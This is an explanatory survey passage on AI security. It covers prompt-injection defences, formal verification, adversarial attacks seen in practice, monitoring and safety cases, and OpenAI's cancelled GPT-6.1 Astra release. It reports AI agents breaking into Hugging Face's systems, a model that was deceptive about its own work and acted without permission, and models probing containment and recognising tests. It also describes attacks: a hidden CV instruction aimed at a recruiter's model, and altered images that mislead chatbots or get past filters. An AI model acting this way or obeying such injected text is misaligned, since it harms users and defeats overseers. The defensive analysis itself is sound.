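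CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the office benchmark on which adaptive attacks defeated several other defences. An undefended system completed 84%, and CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as that system. Part of the drop in completed tasks is hard to avoid. If the user writes, "Do whatever the email from my manager says," nobody can write the program before reading the email, and CaMeL is designed to prevent the system from obeying instructions in emails.

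Later designs make different compromises. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans as it goes, which suits tasks whose later steps depend on earlier results. The system hides untrusted text from the planning model where possible and restricts the agent's actions once the model has read any. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs, the simplest of which lets the model only choose from a fixed list of actions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a rule of thumb for developers, recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

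Such systems are much closer to practical use than a proof about a large network, because the software that needs checking is small and its designers know how it works. But these systems protect only against harmful actions that someone can describe in terms of where data came from and where it may go. They do nothing to make the model's advice correct.

### Deciding what to prove

A classifier can behave very badly even when a proof shows that small pixel changes never alter its output. A classifier that calls every image a cat has this property, and one that mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs has it on every photograph where it gives the same wrong answer after any small change. Certified accuracy excludes these cases because it also requires the answer to be correct, but it can be measured only on images that someone has labelled.

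Some competition problems use more meaningful sets of inputs, such as all the pictures that a camera would take as it moved slightly, though a typical movement in that benchmark is a hundredth of a millimetre. Other problems cover every state that a small machine can be in, and the property to be proved is about safety itself, for example that a controller never takes the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one. These machines have only two to six state variables, and their networks have a few thousand parameters at most.

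Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending this approach to very capable AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Szegedy contributed to the paper, as did Clark Barrett, one of the designers of Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
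- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how both aircraft move, and the specification might require them to stay at least 150 metres apart. The proof would then be about collisions, which do not appear in any of the ten properties. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier could prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

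Under the proposal, an AI could submit each plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof before the plan was carried out. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI could be far more complicated than the checker, and people might not need to analyse its billions of parameters. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines, which Dalrymple led.

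In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that such guarantees would be weak where they matter most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. For instance, nobody has a model of human biology that could show whether a new molecule is harmless. He also pointed out that a proof about a physical machine holds only while the machine matches its description, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

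One of the competition's smallest problems illustrates the first objection. Its 275-parameter network includes a drone controller and a model of the drone's motion, which is a small neural network trained to imitate the usual equations. A verifier can prove that the controller keeps the model stable. Whether it would keep a real drone stable depends on how closely the model matches the equations and how closely the equations match a drone in gusty wind.

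Supporters can reply that engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with imperfect models by adding safety margins, and that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This is convincing for a narrow task with well-understood physics, such as keeping two aircraft apart. It is much less convincing for a general assistant, because the harms often depend on what people do with its answers, and a margin wide enough to cover everything they might do would also rule out most useful answers. More capable AI may help write the models and find the proofs, as Vibecheck suggests. But people would still have to decide whether the specification matches what they intend, and the developers of ACAS Xu discovered that one of their ten properties was wrong only after a verifier had produced 35 counterexamples.

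## Deployed systems, real attackers and what practitioners report

Criminals don't have to keep their changes to an input within a perturbation budget. In the 2018 paper "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, but couldn't find a convincing example.

### What attackers are free to do

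Gilmer and colleagues grouped attackers by what they can submit to a system:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An ordinary input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| Any altered version that keeps the content | A pirate getting a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A banned visitor in disguise, passing guards and a face-recognition camera |
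| Anything that delivers a particular payload | Spam, or malicious software that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

People who stream pirated fights have no reason to hide their changes to the video from viewers, who will tolerate a cropped picture as long as they can watch. Spammers who put advertisements in images often draw the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

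Well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Many justified this with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. But an attacker could knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. Either method works from any angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

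*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly found it unclear how the usual tests apply to deployed systems and noted that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

This argument is about which attacks researchers should study, and it should not reassure anyone who runs a vulnerable system. If attackers don't use gradients because an easier method works, the system may be less secure than its robust accuracy suggests.

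### Attacks found in use

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, for evidence of what attackers do. They found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* uses data from a security company that detects phishing pages with deep learning. These pages imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades. They published 100 evasive pages with the paper.

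These pages are good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages close to the detector's decision boundary, so it would have excluded any phishing page that an attack had caused the detector to classify as harmless with high confidence. An incident database similarly omits attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged the problem, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

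Their other case studies help explain why an attacker might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that combine learned models with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the spammer may not even know a learned model is involved.

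They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, but a criminal might prefer to use twice as many and finish sooner.

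Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers rarely considered such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the time people spent.

The same doubts persist in other areas of security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that monitor a network for intruders, because an outsider can't see the model's parameters, send it trial inputs, or change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. The inability to send trial inputs is the stronger point, since an attacker with enough labels can train a substitute model without seeing the parameters.

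An attacker can also make adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests a malware detector in commercial use, considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. This search is less efficient than one that uses gradients, but it exploits the same errors, so those errors can matter even if real attackers never compute a gradient.

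### What practitioners say about attacks

In July 2022 the researcher Kathrin Grosse presented a survey of machine-learning practitioners at a seminar on security. Some had replied "Why do so?" when asked whether they secured their systems. Apruzzese and colleagues, most of whom attended, began their paper soon afterwards. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought that attackers need few resources to compute an adversarial example but many to build a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

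A lack of tools, as well as indifference, can leave machine learning systems undefended. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of the organisations said they did not have the right tools to secure their systems. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and concluded that the six attacks researchers study most could all occur in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that real attackers would rarely get.

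These answers are better evidence of what companies are prepared for than of how often they are attacked. Practitioners can report only the attacks they notice, and a company without detection tools will notice few. Some may count an evaded spam filter as an attack on machine learning, while others may regard it as ordinary spam. Companies also have reasons to keep successful attacks quiet, and people who agree to an interview about security are probably more interested in it than most. All these surveys predate the widespread use of language-model agents that can read email and use other software.

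### Pictures that a chatbot sees differently

Nearly invisible changes to images became more important to study when companies released models that answer questions about pictures. Someone who asks Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whether a photograph is genuine assumes that Grok sees what he sees. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a May 2026 study from ETH Zurich, tested attacks that exploit this trust. The photograph looks ordinary to a person, but the model answers as if it showed something else. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because its answer is faithful to its mistaken reading of the image.

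The researchers had no access to the commercial models' parameters, so they altered images to mislead public image models and relied on the same images misleading the commercial models too. They used a technique from 2016 and avoided newer methods to show the least that an attacker could achieve. In most tests, they changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked six models, five times per photograph, whether the event was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten public figures to make models mistake each person for each of the other nine, producing 90 images. They left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the second test because both refuse to identify people in pictures.

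| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for events, 3.1 Pro for people) | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

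The first column is based on only eight photographs, so the differences between models are rough estimates. Claude's 37.5% is 15 answers out of 40. The last column counts every failure to name the right person, including answers that named nobody, so it partly measures how easily the changes confuse a model.

In a third test, the researchers tried to get explicit images past filters. Three image generators had refused every request to redraw ten explicit photographs as cartoons. After the researchers altered the photographs, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the kind of alteration, and the cartoons kept the explicit content. Two commercial detectors also classified the altered photographs as harmless. The study's headline success rate of 22% to 100% combines this test with the identity test, neither of which included Claude Opus 4.6.

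Some of the most worrying results come from single examples. Five models said all five times that an acne drug known to cause birth defects was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini recognised the drug. The researchers used a budget of 32 steps because the models could read the text on the packaging, which made it harder to disguise. In a shopping test, all six models recommended a $50 watch over a $440 one after the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch.

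According to the study, such attacks could spread misinformation, damage reputations, get banned images past filters and help dishonest sellers. But these were researchers' tests, not observed crimes. The researchers measured the models' answers, not how many people would believe them. They chose the images by hand, and some alterations were visible at high resolution. A long answer could also give the attack away, for example by naming a product that was not in the picture.

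A low success rate per image is still poor protection, because a real attacker can test images in private and publish only one that works. If each version had an independent 22% chance of success, ten versions would give about a 92% chance of at least one success. The chances are probably not independent, because some pictures are harder to disguise than others.

This partly answers the challenge that Gilmer and colleagues set in 2018. If an attacker wants Grok to tell people that a famous photograph is fake, the photograph has to look normal to those people. The attacker could forge a screenshot of Grok's answer instead, but a public reply from Grok's own account is more convincing. The other attacks can be less subtle. Like the boxing pirate, someone trying to get an explicit image past a filter can accept visible changes, and a seller only needs a product photo that doesn't look suspicious.

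The researchers reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, in February 2026 and had received no response when they published. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date.

### Whether anyone can fully prevent prompt injection

Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a prompt injection against a language model, without using gradients. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that people regularly report such attacks. He gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in his CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve him for interview.

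Security engineers often compare this to SQL injection, an attack on databases. A vulnerable website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type something that changes the command. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

David C argues that nobody can make the same repair in a language model. The model receives its developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to follow the hidden text. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

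His argument applies to current language models and is not a proof about all possible ones. He also recommends designs such as CaMeL, which put the safeguards in ordinary software outside the model.

He bases his practical advice on treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with more authority than the people who might trick it. He endorses the rule that a model processing a person's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads email from strangers therefore couldn't use any tool that a stranger shouldn't control. He also advises companies to log failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

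OpenAI took a similar position the same month in a post about its Atlas browser, which includes an agent. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, and thought the problem would probably never be fully solved.

David C worries that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Safer methods became the default only after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design against prompt injection from the start.

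### Why companies release systems without a guarantee

Many learned systems are useful because of their average performance. Suppose a bank's filter stops 95 of every 100 fraudulent payments. If criminals learn to evade it and the figure drops to 70, the bank still loses much less than it would without a filter, and it can retrain the model. Gilmer and colleagues describe malware detectors that companies deploy while assuming a determined attacker can fool them. These detectors can still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or help experts decide which files to examine first.

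This reasoning works best when each error does little harm and that harm falls on the operator. It is much weaker for an agent that can delete a company's files, because one serious error may outweigh the value of months of good work. It also fails when the harm falls on someone else. If an altered photograph causes a chatbot to defame someone, that person suffers most of the harm, so the chatbot's owner has less reason to prevent it.

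Competition also makes it harder for companies to wait. By August 2026, stricter security requirements had caused OpenAI significant costs and delays in its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A month later, when OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, the blogger thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic could hold back its own next large models because it was ahead. This is one commentator's opinion, but it suggests that a company that is behind would find waiting harder. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Common standards could reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

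The European Union's AI Act does not require proof either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as some used to select job applicants, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It mentions adversarial examples by name and requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to them. A developer could comply by testing and monitoring a system even if nobody can prove how it will behave. These duties have been postponed until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

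Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for such models. These practices manage risk but fall well short of guaranteeing how a model will behave. A law that demanded proof of good behaviour would effectively ban today's large models, so legislators who want to allow them have to accept weaker evidence.

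### Monitoring and safety cases

Developers also need assurance about how a system will behave when no one is attacking it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this incident, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, made it more urgent for OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

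OpenAI extended its monitoring to more tasks in which models use tools. As Help Net Security describes it, one set of classifiers examines the model's internal activity at every token. When something looks wrong, automated investigators review the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flagged it. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

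A safety case combines evidence of this sort into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which can include a proof but can also rely on tests, expert judgement and physical barriers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

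A safety case that relies on more than one safeguard has to justify any claim that they fail independently. Suppose a sandbox, which isolates a model from other computers, stops 99% of the model's attempts to escape, and a monitor catches 90% of all attempts. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. If the monitor misses every attempt that gets through the sandbox, the figure rises to one in 100. Failures are likely to be related when the same capable model is trying to defeat both safeguards, because a model that can find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor.

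On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

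The proposed guidelines cover training, containment and live monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, check whether models can tell when they are being tested, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Checking for test awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could make the other evidence misleading.

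*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes OpenAI's review process for training runs. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

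These rules let people inside the company stop a project, and auditors are supposed to have enough access to check the claims. But the people with vetoes work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the process into practice when it published the guidelines. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover how to justify releasing the finished model.

### A release that tests stopped

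That same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

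Test results can therefore lead a developer to stop a launch despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But the comparison Jain described was with an earlier model that OpenAI had released without a guarantee of how it would behave. Better results on both tests would not have given OpenAI such a guarantee for GPT-6.1 Astra either.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a popular, profitable model that was hard to prove safe. The company hoped to train the same base model further and use it for future versions of GPT-6.

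In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. It also said that models should be trained without live internet access, because it could not yet fully rely on their alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. To test this containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or escape in other ways. These tests can find weaknesses before a new model does, but the new model may be better at escaping than the models used in the tests.
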